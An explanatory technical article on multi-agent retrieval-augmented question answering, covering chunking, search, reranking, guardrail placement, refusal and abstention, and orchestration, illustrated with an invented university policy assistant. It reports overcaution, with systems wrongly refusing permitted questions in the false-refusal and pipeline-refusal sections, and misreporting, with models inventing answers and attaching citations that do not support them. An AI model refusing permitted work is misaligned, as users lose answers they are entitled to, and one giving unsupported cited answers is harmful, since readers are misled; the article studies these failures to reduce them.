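# Multi-agent question answering over retrieved documents: dividing the work, placing the checks and refusing

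## How a system answers questions from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a language model receives a question along with passages retrieved for it from a collection of documents, and then answers. A model learns nothing new once its training ends, and much of what people ask about was never in the training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Retraining a model on such material requires access to its internal weights, which many providers withhold, but changing the documents does not require that access.

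University rules are a typical subject. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, describe an assistant that answers students' policy questions at the University of South Carolina, and tested it on 16 policy documents. Suppose that an invented university runs something similar, and that students send it these five questions:

1. "What is the last day to drop a course this autumn without a mark on my transcript?" The academic calendar gives the date.
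2. "Which electives should I take next term?" The university forbids the assistant to recommend courses.
3. "How do I renew my passport?" Passports lie outside the assistant's subject.
4. "Can a summer internship abroad count towards my language requirement?" This is a proper question about academic policy, but no document in the collection covers it.
5. "When must I apply to graduate, and what is the fee for applying late?" The documents give the date and say nothing of a fee.

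The assistant can fully answer the drop-deadline question and half of the graduation question. It should refuse the electives, passport and internship questions, each for a different reason. A refusal here means any response that declines to give the requested answer.

### From a document to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, usually called chunks. Carolina Guide's chunks run from 100 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neighbouring chunks share 80 to 120 tokens. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) explains that large chunks carry more context but also more irrelevant text, while small ones are easier to find but may lack the context that gives them meaning. For example, a chunk that reads "The deadline is 3 September" is little use if the heading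 that names the term is in a different chunk. Carolina Guide therefore repeats the section heading at the top of each chunk.

Splitting documents into chunks can permanently lose an answer. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut paragraphs into chunks without overlap, discarded leftovers of 20 tokens or fewer, and checked whether the answers to 500 questions survived. Before any search took place, 23 answers were lost with 80-token chunks and three with 140-token chunks. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlap, the obvious remedy, and identified splitting at sentence boundaries as the most cost-effective method. Keeping the short leftovers may take fewer resources than adding overlap.

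Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers (1,536 of them in Carolina Guide). Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When the drop-deadline question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system ranks the chunks by their closeness to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

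Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A chunk about "withdrawal without a grade" can score well without containing the word "drop". Carolina Guide takes the 20 best chunks and ignores any with a similarity below 0.15.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that the length of the vectors puts a mathematical limit on how many different sets of documents an embedding search can return. Leading embedding models failed a test that the researchers built around this limit, although its queries were extremely simple. Keyword search uses a standard formula, BM25, to score a passage by the exact words it shares with the question. It misses paraphrases, but Tang and colleagues consider it often the safer choice for names and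 identifiers, such as a course code. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Some systems use no embeddings. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), models that searched long chat histories with a plain text-matching command answered more of 116 questions correctly than models with embedding search. The paper does not claim that keyword search is better in general.

An embedding model processes the question and the chunk separately. The search is fast because the chunk vectors are computed in advance, but the two texts are not compared directly until a reranker is applied. The common type of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one chunk together and outputs a relevance score. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it reorders only a shortlist of search results.

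Whether reranking helps depends on the search that came before it. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a cross-encoder to rerank the top 100 keyword results for 97 standard test queries. The ranking score (nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards relevant passages near the top of the first ten) rose from 49 to 71. On 500 questions about PDF files, the same cross-encoder made the results of an embedding search worse. The share of questions with the answer's chunk in the top five fell from 89% to 77%. When a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the same shortlist, the share rose to 96%. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, measured a modest gain from a cross-encoder on finance and grammar questions, from 45.5 to 48 on average. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), reranking improved searches that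 require reasoning, but the strongest embedding model on its own still did better on ordinary searches by meaning. An operator who already has a good embedding search should test whether a reranker improves it before adding one.

Carolina Guide reranks for variety instead. It picks chunks one at a time, each time choosing the chunk d with the highest value of

0.7 × sim(d, q) − 0.3 × (highest similarity between d and any chunk already picked)

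so that ten near-copies of one rule do not crowd out everything else. Ten chunks remain. Without the variety term, the share of test questions with a relevant chunk among those ten fell from 98.9% to 96.7%, which on 90 questions is a difference of two.

The system then builds a prompt from the selected chunks, the question and an instruction, typically to use only the supplied text and to report when the answer is not there. The language model writes its answer from this prompt. Adding more chunks does not always improve the answer. When Muthyam raised the number from two to five, the search found the right source for 83% of questions instead of 73%, but the answers were best with three chunks and worst with five. That test used FLAN-T5 base, a small, old model whose input was cut off at 512 tokens, which probably explains part of the drop. Bennani saw quality fall beyond about 2,500 tokens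 with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Neither threshold is likely to hold for the best models of late 2026.

The last step is adding citations. In Carolina Guide, the model puts markers in its draft, and ordinary software fills in the title and section from the university's database. The assistant therefore cannot cite a document that does not exist, but it can still cite a real one that does not support the sentence. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, a model can answer from memory and then add a citation that is merely plausible.

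Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, found a gap of this kind in strong models. They gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ten scientific documents per question, some of them irrelevant. About 90% of GPT-5.5's citations and all of Opus's were to relevant documents. But when another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the answers claim by claim, it found support in the cited documents for only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Opus's. The answers had low groundedness, meaning that the retrieved text did not support much of what they asserted. These percentages are rough because the test covered 47 questions and relied on one uncalibrated judge.

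### Why invented answers become rarer but do not disappear

Retrieval can greatly reduce wrong answers. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products and to GPT-5.4 without documents. GPT-5.4 answered about 56% of them wrongly, while the products answered 2 to 3% wrongly. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three products. The test conditions were also favourable, since the collection held one document for each question and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. Results can be much worse on harder material. *SoK* (2026), a survey, cites legal research tools that produced invented content at rates of up to 33% despite retrieval.

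Some failures occur because the collection doesn't contain the answer. This was true of the other 18 questions in the commercial test, which a system that keeps to its documents should decline to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 17% of the trials on these questions, OpenAI's in 22% and Google's in 98%. Eighteen questions are too few to separate the first two products, but Google's clearly answered more often. Many of its answers were correct, because the model had learned the facts in training. Training doesn't help in this way with the internship question, where the model may well supply another university's rule.

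In other cases the answer is in the collection, but the system fails to retrieve it. The calendar entry might rank 21st when the system keeps 20 chunks. Sometimes the model receives the right passage but misreads it, perhaps by taking the drop date for half-term courses from the line below. The two problems seem about equally common. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analysed 200 errors and attributed 32.5% to retrieval and 31% to wrong answers from a model that had the correct evidence; the rest came from the design of that particular system. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) isolates misreading by giving models the right passages. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model it tested, still produced unsupported facts and figures in some of its 250 answers.

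Contradictory documents, such as last year's calendar kept alongside this year's, make misreading more likely. Zahweh and colleagues added altered versions of documents to a collection and asked 200 questions about the altered passages. In the setup with the cross-encoder, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 51%. The main change was that GPT-4o mini declined to answer more often; it seldom repeated the false value.

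Each of these failures needs a different fix. Someone has to write a missing policy, while a missed passage calls for better search and a misreading calls for a stronger model or a check on the answer. *RAGExplorer* (2026) automates the diagnosis by testing in order whether the content exists, whether it ranked high enough, whether it entered the final prompt, and whether the model extracted it. A student who sees only the answer can't make this diagnosis. In the commercial test, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers came with citations, and all of Google's had retrieved passages attached.

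### Three designs

An agent is a language-model call, or a loop of calls, with its own role, instructions and inputs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word more narrowly, for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls a system that follows predefined paths a workflow. Work on multi-agent question answering often does not make this distinction. Torkian and Zhou describe Carolina Guide as five agents, although these always run in the same order. The first classifies the question, the second retrieves documents, and the others draft, check and assemble the answer.

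What separates the designs is who decides the next step. Ferrazzi and colleagues distinguish three:

- The basic pipeline retrieves a fixed number of passages and generates an answer. It searches even for the passport question.
- The enhanced pipeline adds fixed modules, each meant to cure a known weakness. A router decides whether a question needs a search at all, a rewriter rephrases the question to resemble the documents, and a reranker reorders the results. The designer has set the route in advance. Carolina Guide belongs here.
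- In the agentic system the model chooses. It receives search as a tool and decides whether to use it, with what words, how often, and when to stop. *A-RAG* (2026), for instance, gives the model both an embedding search and a keyword search to pick from.

Repetition alone does not make a system agentic, as Tang and colleagues stress, because a designer can program a loop too.

For the graduation question, a basic pipeline searches once with the whole sentence, and passages about the deadline may fill the list. An enhanced pipeline can include a module that splits every double question and searches for each half. An agentic system might find the deadline but no passage that gives a fee, search again for "late charge", and then have to decide whether to stop. *SoK* warns that in an agentic system, an invented claim in an early step can become the basis of the next search, so the error reinforces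 itself. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results.

### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is a check, separate from the answering step, that can block, change or redirect a question, a retrieved passage or an answer. An instruction in the answering prompt, such as "never recommend courses", is not a guardrail, because nothing enforces it except the model that might break it. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails as intermediaries between two components, so their possible positions are the points between steps in the pipeline.

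| Position | What the check can examine | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the question, before retrieval | The question alone | Reject it, rephrase it, mask personal data | Stops the electives and passport questions |
| On the retrieved passages | The question and the passages | Remove or edit passages, or end the process | Finds nothing that settles the internship question |
| On the draft | The question, the passages and the full answer | Withhold the answer or edit it | Removes an invented late fee from the graduation answer |

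Carolina Guide has a check at each point. Its first agent refuses forbidden questions before any search, the system refuses to answer when no chunk passes the 0.15 similarity limit, and a later agent corrects or rejects drafts that break the university's rules.

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a guardrail library, lists two more positions. Dialog guardrails steer a conversation over several turns, and execution guardrails check a model's calls to outside tools and the results. Execution guardrails matter most in agentic systems, where each search is a tool call the model has chosen to make. According to NVIDIA, checks on the user's input and the model's output are the most common. Xu and colleagues caution against placing guardrails at every position, since redundant ones make a system more complex and less efficient.

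## Why a system may decline, and when it can know

A check can use only the information that exists at its position in the pipeline, so the reason for a refusal limits how early the system can refuse. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on refusal, express the decision through several scores between 0 and 1, where x is the user's question and y is the model's drafted answer:

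- a(x) measures how answerable the question is.
- h(x) measures how well the question agrees with human values, and h(x, y) does the same for the question and answer together.
- c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in the answer.

The system refuses outright if any score is 0. It can compute a(x) and h(x) before drafting an answer, but h(x, y) and c(x, y) require a draft. Wen and colleagues treat missing context as a fault of the question. But RAG retrieves passages after the question is asked, so a(x) combines two separate decisions, whether any documents could answer the question and whether the retrieved passages do.

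A system makes a policy refusal when the operator's rules forbid the answer, even if the system could give it. It abstains when the question or the evidence does not permit a reliable answer. Either kind of refusal is early if it comes before the system has drafted an answer.

| Reason for refusing | What the decision requires | Earliest point | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator forbids the answer | The question and the rules | Before retrieval | The electives question |
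| The subject is out of scope | The question and a description of the scope | Before retrieval | The passport question |
| Nobody can know the answer | The question and general knowledge, such as today's date | Before retrieval | The winner of a future election |
| A premise is false | A fact that contradicts the premise | Before retrieval if the model knows the fact, otherwise after it | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" |
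| The question lacks a detail | The question, and often the passages that show which details matter | Before retrieval if the wording reveals the gap, otherwise after it | "Is a pet allowed?" |
| The evidence is insufficient | The question and the passages | After retrieval | The internship question, and the fee in the graduation question |
| The draft makes unsupported claims | The passages and the draft | After drafting | An invented late fee |

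The operator sets both the scope and the rules, so refusing either the passport question or the electives question is a policy refusal. The system should abstain on the internship question, but that question looks the same as the drop-deadline question until the search finds no rule. Evidence is sufficient when the retrieved passages together contain everything the answer requires, and for the graduation question they contain only half. If the draft supplies a fee anyway, the system needs a draft check, which examines the complete answer before the user sees it. The drop-deadline question should pass every check, but the draft might still give the wrong date or add a course recommendation that breaks the rules.

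A system can also refuse a question it should refuse, but only because its search found nothing relevant. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, point out that a Disney chatbot will probably refuse to explain how to commit a financial crime, but only because its documents don't cover the subject. In Torkian and Zhou's guardrail test of Carolina Guide, the system refused an out-of-scope question because the search failed, and they left that question out of the score. Such a refusal lasts only until the collection covers the subject. If the university adds a study-abroad guide that mentions passports, the search will find it.

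### Permitted questions that sound forbidden

"Which electives count towards a history degree?" shares its main word with the forbidden electives question, but the documents contain the rule it asks about. Declining it would be a false refusal, because the system is allowed and able to answer. The *XSTest* (2023) test set includes similar harmless requests, such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program). The paper treats refusals of such prompts as evidence of lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to a word rather than to the request. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to reject more harmful prompts may also make it reject more harmless ones that resemble them.

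The table still applies here, since the question contains all the information the decision requires, but the check has to interpret the whole request. Torkian and Zhou found that strict guardrails often left students with valid questions no way to proceed. So when Carolina Guide rejects a question as out of scope, it searches the permitted documents for the question's keywords and offers reworded versions for the student to click. This adds about 150 milliseconds, and Torkian and Zhou have not yet tested it with students. In their 30-question test, the system answered 14 of the 15 harmless questions.

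*XSTest* considers some false refusals tolerable if they make a model much safer on dangerous prompts. That argument is weaker for a university assistant, where answering a forbidden question results only in unauthorised course advice.

### Defective questions

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, sort defective questions into three kinds and pair each with similar questions that have an answer:

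- The answer is unknown: "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" The paired question asks where the last World Cup took place.
- A premise is false: "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The paired question asks how many cubs a tiger has.
- A detail is missing: "What is the capital of Georgia?" The paired question specifies the country.

In their tests, access to search made models more likely to answer the defective versions.

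Retrieval helps most with false premises. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such defects into 889 multi-step questions and tested ten models with a search tool, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The share of questions that a model declined, corrected or queried for the right reason ranged across models from 17 to 59% for false premises, 11 to 27% for unknown answers, and 1 to 12% for missing details. Their explanation is that a document can contradict a false premise, but the model gets no comparable signal to stop looking for an unknown answer. When a detail is missing, the model tends to assume a plausible one and carry on. The prompts contained no instruction to decline, which probably lowered all these figures, and only 86 of the questions lacked a detail.

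A model that has learned that tigers are mammals can reject the question about eggs before any search. It cannot do this with premises about one university, such as the graduation question's assumption that there is a fee for late applications. If a document states that the university accepts no late applications, retrieving it shows that the premise is false, and the assistant should correct it. *CREPE* (2022) argues that such a correction is an answer, so a false premise need not lead to a refusal.

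If the documents do not mention a fee, the premise is unverified. In practice, counts of false and unverified premises can differ widely. Two papers each examined 100 questions that human annotators had marked unanswerable, drawn from the same collection of search-engine queries. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) found a false premise in 2% of its sample. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), which sampled only questions with words such as "who" and "which", found that 30% were unanswerable because the accompanying document did not confirm a premise. For a question about buying a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, the paper suggests replying that the system could not verify that anyone sells them.

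A check that treats unverified premises as false rejects many true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested how well models judge individual premises in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. On simple factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false premises but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, with four retrieved passages, it accepted only 31 of 116 true premises. They also labelled 100 real chatbot questions and found a false premise in about 13. If a system received that mixture, with one premise per question, it would rightly challenge about 12 questions and wrongly challenge about 21, even at the better of Gemini's two results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they cannot prove. A premise check therefore needs a third outcome, "not confirmed", which the system should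 handle as insufficient evidence.

Sometimes a system can also tell that a question lacks a necessary detail only after it has searched. "Is a pet allowed?", an example from Peng and colleagues, plainly names no place. But in an example from Baidya (2026), *PassiveQA*, a worker asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the correct clause, which requires two years of continuous service, and answers yes, although the worker has been there for only fourteen months. The question doesn't show that anything is missing, and a check that the draft is grounded might well pass the answer, because it restates the clause faithfully. To catch the error, the system has to compare the clause's conditions with what the worker has disclosed. Baidya recommends asking when the user can supply the missing information, and abstaining when no clarification would help.

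A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to ask a clarifying question only if two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. If it can reliably give only one answer, it should give that one, and if it can give none, it should abstain. By this rule, an assistant whose documents cover only US states can answer "Atlanta" to the question about Georgia. Whether to ask therefore depends on the documents as well as the wording, so the system should decide after retrieval.

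*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) likewise takes the possible readings of a question from the retrieved text. With two or three readings, the response lists each with a short answer. With roughly four to eight, it lists the options alone, and with more, it asks an open question. If the calendar has separate drop dates for full-term and half-term courses, the assistant can give both. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask for clarification by default, so a designer has to build this behaviour in.

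### Questions that the documents partly cover

Partial evidence can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. In *CLADE* (2026), small models read pages that lacked the answer, though some gave the broader family it belongs to. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 84% of questions when the page had nothing relevant, but on only 55% when it gave the family. The rate fell from 45% to 18% for OLMo 2 and from 75% to 43% for Granite. Many of the additional answers were wrong. For the internship question, a comparable page might state that work abroad can earn credit, without mentioning the language requirement.

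The graduation question is different, because the documents fully answer one part of it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study of such questions, run in November. Each question has three parts. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English score the university requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. Mohammadi wrote five questions and six sets of reference material for each. Three sets cover a single part each, one covers parts 1 and 2, one covers parts 1 and 3, and one covers all three. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 parts that the material covers and 40 that it does not.

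The incomplete sets were designed to lead readers to unsupported conclusions. For a question about Britain's immigration health surcharge, one set states that the user must pay it and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement as the user. It doesn't state what the payment buys, but a reader may easily conclude that healthcare is free for everyone once the surcharge is paid.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times, with the material placed in the prompt, so the study involved no retrieval. Mohammadi then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to point out any part the material did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part.

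| Judge's verdict | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added to the answer | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction almost eliminated invented answers to the uncovered parts, but it also made Llama withhold some answers that it had. Baidya argues that a model needs further training to decline reliably, and that changes to prompts and retrieval are not enough. Mohammadi's result is evidence against such a general claim, but it comes from an easier task in which the models did not have to decide when to ask for a detail.

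Most of the remaining errors overstated the material, for example by turning "Most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". The judge often missed these errors. On the same answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found an added claim in 17% of covered parts for Haiku, up from 2%, and 19% for Llama, up from 8%. Even so, its labels matched Mohammadi's own blind labels on only 22 of 30 parts. One person wrote all the cases and labels, so the drop in invented answers is much more certain than the exact rate of overstatement.

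A single label of "answered" or "refused" cannot describe these responses. The correct reply to the graduation question gives the date and declines to give a fee. If an evaluator labels this reply "answered", it gets the same label as a reply that invents a fee. If the evaluator treats partial evidence as insufficient and expects "refused", it rewards a system for withholding a date it has found. Judging each part separately avoids both mistakes. It also lets the evaluator record the overstated English score as a case where the system was right to answer but claimed too much.

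### Forms of non-answer

A system that does not give everything the user requested can respond in several ways:

- A clean refusal declines and offers no substitute: "The documents do not cover internships."
- A hedge admits that the evidence is missing and then supplies related or speculative content anyway: "The documents do not cover internships, but universities usually accept them."
- A partial answer gives what the documents support and identifies what they lack, such as the graduation date without a fee.
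- A clarifying question requests a detail that the user can supply, such as the worker's length of service.
- A referral directs the user to a person, such as an academic adviser for the electives question.

Hedged answers make refusals easy to miscount. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-agent system for questions about Korean policy reports with a basic pipeline, using Qwen3 14B for both. The test set had 100 questions, including ten that the reports could not answer, and each question was run three times. The five-agent system never refused outright. In the first run it hedged on nine of the ten unanswerable questions and answered the other. Its refusal count for that run is therefore nine if hedges count as refusals and zero if they count as answers.

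The basic pipeline cleanly refused all ten unanswerable questions in every run, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of these false refusals, the search had found at least one relevant passage. It had found all the relevant passages in only one case per run, so a partial answer may often have been the best available response.

Khoeurn and colleagues identified hedges by searching the text for phrases such as "cannot be found", which good partial answers also contain. The overlap hardly affected MARO's results, where at most one answerable question per run was labelled a hedge, but it would distort a test with many questions like the graduation one.

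The standard for a good response also varies. In their written criteria, Peng and colleagues accept an outright refusal when a question lacks a detail. But in the prompt for their automatic judge, they class "I don't know" as an unacceptable reply to "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?", because the model should have asked which country the user meant.

Carolina Guide combines two of these forms. When a search fails, it declines to answer and refers the student to a human adviser. The referral suits the internship question because the university's staff can make a ruling that no document contains. It would be a poor response to the worker asking about redundancy pay, who only needs to state their length of service.

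## How the work is divided among agents

Orchestration is the set of rules or the model that determines which agent runs next and what input it receives. Question-answering systems mostly use five patterns, often combined.

| Pattern | What decides the next step | What the agents pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | The designer, in advance | Each agent's output goes to the next agent |
| Router | A rule, a classifier or a model, once per question | The question goes down one of several paths |
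| Search loop | One model, after each result | The model keeps its own record of searches and results |
| Supervisor and workers | A lead model | Sub-questions go out to the workers and findings come back |
| Filtering or choosing | The designer, with scores or votes that select among outputs | Scored passages or competing drafts go to a final step |

Developers can get much of this coordination ready-made. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announces stable versions of several patterns, including agents that work in a fixed sequence or in parallel, and a manager agent that directs specialists.

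### A fixed sequence: Carolina Guide

Carolina Guide, which Torkian and Zhou described in June 2026, runs five agents in a set order. If the invented university had the same system, the drop-deadline question would pass through it like this:

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The student's question | The type of question and the department whose documents to search |
| Retriever | The question and the department | Ten chunks from published documents, including the calendar entry |
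| Draft Answerer | The question and the chunks | "The last day is 12 October", with a marker for the calendar chunk |
| Policy Guardrail | The draft and the university's rules | The same draft, because it breaks no rule |
| Response Composer | The approved draft and the document records | The answer with the calendar's title and section, a confidence score, and a flag if the student needs an adviser |

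The Orchestrator has little control over a question's route. It can refuse the question or choose a department, but it can't skip an agent or order a second search. The Retriever and the Response Composer barely qualify as agents, since ordinary software can search a database and fill in citations without calling a language model.

The Orchestrator recognises the electives question as a request for a course recommendation and returns a prewritten refusal, so no other agent runs. If the student instead asks, "What do most history students take next term?", the Orchestrator may let the question through. The Retriever may then find the list of history electives, and the Draft Answerer may suggest two of them. The Policy Guardrail checks the draft for course recommendations, speculation, personal data and rules from the wrong campus. It corrects minor violations and replaces drafts that have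 serious ones with the standard refusal.

The Policy Guardrail does not check for wrong dates. If the Draft Answerer copies the date for half-term courses from the line below, the draft passes, and the Response Composer adds a citation to the right document. Early errors also limit what later agents can do. If the Orchestrator picks the wrong department, the database filter hides the calendar, and the Draft Answerer cannot request it. In the one test question about campuses, an error passed through the whole sequence. The question concerned the Aiken campus, but the system retrieved rules for Columbia and did not detect the mismatch.

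Errors become harder to detect when several agents rewrite each other's text. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a sequence of four GPT-4o mini agents that researched, analysed, wrote up and reviewed company finances. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the research step. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the altered figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer, who has no source documents, approves the report as consistent. GPT-4o, also without the documents, flagged 72% of the altered figures right after the research step but only 51% in the final report.

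In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 61% of the errors survived when nothing checked them, 58% survived with a check at the end, and 16% survived with checks after every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the comparison favours the early checks, because they passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report an error and so had almost no way to reduce the number that survived. A final check that could withhold the report would have kept more errors from the reader. The checks also compared figures with reference data, which a system in real use would have to find in its documents.

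Carolina Guide is less exposed to this problem because only one agent writes the answer, and it works from the original passages. A designer who adds more writing steps can reduce the risk by giving each step the original passages along with the text.

### Citations built from records

Carolina Guide keeps its documents in a relational database, and its search index is a copy that software can rebuild at any time. When staff publish a policy, the software gives it a new version number, splits it into chunks and records the position of each one. Each vector in the index has an identifier made from the document, the version and the chunk number, so every search result can be traced to a record. The Response Composer uses that record to fill in each title and section, so the model can't invent a source. The model also can't cite unpublished drafts, because the search excludes them.

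APS-RAG, an assistant for staff at an X-ray research facility, uses a similar method (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026, *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*). Every indexed record keeps its original identifier, so a citation links to the logbook entry or repair request itself. Systems without such a link can lose track of their sources. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three systems that write long research reports and found that one, MS-Agent, sometimes cited an intermediate agent's notes instead of a document. Looking up the citation in a document database would catch that mistake.

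However, the lookup does not compare the source with the sentence that cites it. If the Draft Answerer invents a $50 fee for late graduation applications and marks the calendar chunk as its source, the Response Composer will print the calendar's correct title and section beside the false claim. Hirsch and colleagues found this failure repeatedly in another of their systems, TrajectoryKit, which attached invented statistics to sources that did not contain them.

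Carolina Guide also requires at least one citation in every substantive answer. This rule can stop a draft that has no source, but a single citation satisfies it, however many claims the answer makes. An answer that cites a source for a correct graduation date could therefore pass even if it also includes an invented fee. Catching the fee requires a check that compares each claim with the retrieved passages.

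### A router that picks a path

A router can choose where to search as well as whether to search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst's assistant that looks for the company's leave policy in internal documents, yesterday's central bank announcement on the web, and quarterly revenue in a database. The router may be a set of keyword rules, a small trained classifier or a language model. A language model handles unfamiliar questions best, but it adds a model call for every question.

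Some routers adjust the search instead of choosing a source. APS-RAG runs up to three searches, by embedding, by keyword and through a graph of linked facts, and gives each document d the score

score(d) = Σ w / (60 + r)

The sum covers the searches that found the document, r is its rank in each search, and w is the weight of that search. The router sorts questions into eight types and sets the weights for each type. For questions that ask for a specific value, keyword search has a weight of 0.5 and the graph 0.2; these two weights are swapped for troubleshooting questions. Sainju and colleagues chose the weights by hand from operating experience.

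A routing error is hard to recognise from the answer. If the router sends the drop-deadline question to the tuition office's documents, the system finds no date and abstains, and the student sees the same message as if no document covered the question. Tang and colleagues point out that the system can discover such a mistake only by running the path it did not take. *Cost-Aware Query Routing in RAG* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a rule-based router that logs the tokens, delay and a rough measure of quality for every question so that developers can look for paths that perform badly.

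When it is unclear whether a step will help, running it may be safer than skipping it. In development tests for *Beyond the Query* (2026), which concerns collections not limited to text, routing mistakes that skipped a helpful step did more total damage than those that ran an unhelpful one.

### One agent that searches in a loop

Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a search loop that they built at Microsoft for company documents. The model has four tools:

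- Search sends up to five versions of a query to the company's existing search engine. It returns up to ten results for each, with titles, short extracts and reference numbers.
- Find looks for particular words inside one document.
- Open displays up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting wherever the model chooses.
- Summarize condenses the work so far when the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens, and keeps the sources that the model selects.

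If the academic calendar didn't list the fee needed to answer the graduation question, the model could then find and open the fee schedule. Carolina Guide would instead search once and answer from ten chunks.

The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of calling a tool. After 15 rounds, the software stops the search and makes the model answer from whatever it has found. That limit controls the cost, but it could lead the model to invent a fee unless the instructions also allow it to abstain.

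The models usually stopped well before the limit. On BRIGHT, a set of 861 difficult questions from online forums, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 4.48 tool calls per question on average and GPT-5 mini made 4.79. Claude searched less and opened more documents than GPT-5 mini. When GPT-5 mini could send only one query per call instead of several, it needed 6.79 calls to reach similar accuracy.

| Questions | Tokens with one search | Tokens with AgenticRAG | Ratio |
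|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT (861 questions) | 20,400 | 52,300 | 2.6 |
| FinanceBench (150 questions) | 14,700 | 114,800 | 7.8 |

FinanceBench questions cost more to answer because they concern company filings that average 143 pages. The additional reading greatly improved accuracy on both sets, but many workplace questions do not need it. In trial deployments, Suresh and colleagues therefore put a router in front of the loop to send simple questions to a basic pipeline. Such a router could send the drop-deadline question to the basic pipeline and the graduation question to the loop.

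A loop can help the model recover from a bad search, but the model can also keep repeating a mistake. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that searched for information on the broadcaster NBC when it needed CBS, repeated the same useless search four times and then invented an answer. A second system, which scored each step as it went, detected the mistake and changed its approach. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) lists other faults that can enter at any search, such as an outdated document, a query that drifts from the original question, or one wrong fact in an otherwise relevant passage. Checking only the final answer may not reveal which search introduced the fault.

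### A supervisor with parallel workers

A supervisor splits a question into parts and gives each part to a worker with its own search loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes such a design. A lead agent writes a plan and starts several subagents, which search at the same time and return their findings. The lead agent can then order more research or write the report. Finally, a citation agent compares the report with the documents and adds the references.

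Workers' instructions often cause errors. When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent gave its workers only the instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Even with these instructions, the lead agent had to wait for each group of workers to finish and could not redirect a worker that had strayed from its task.

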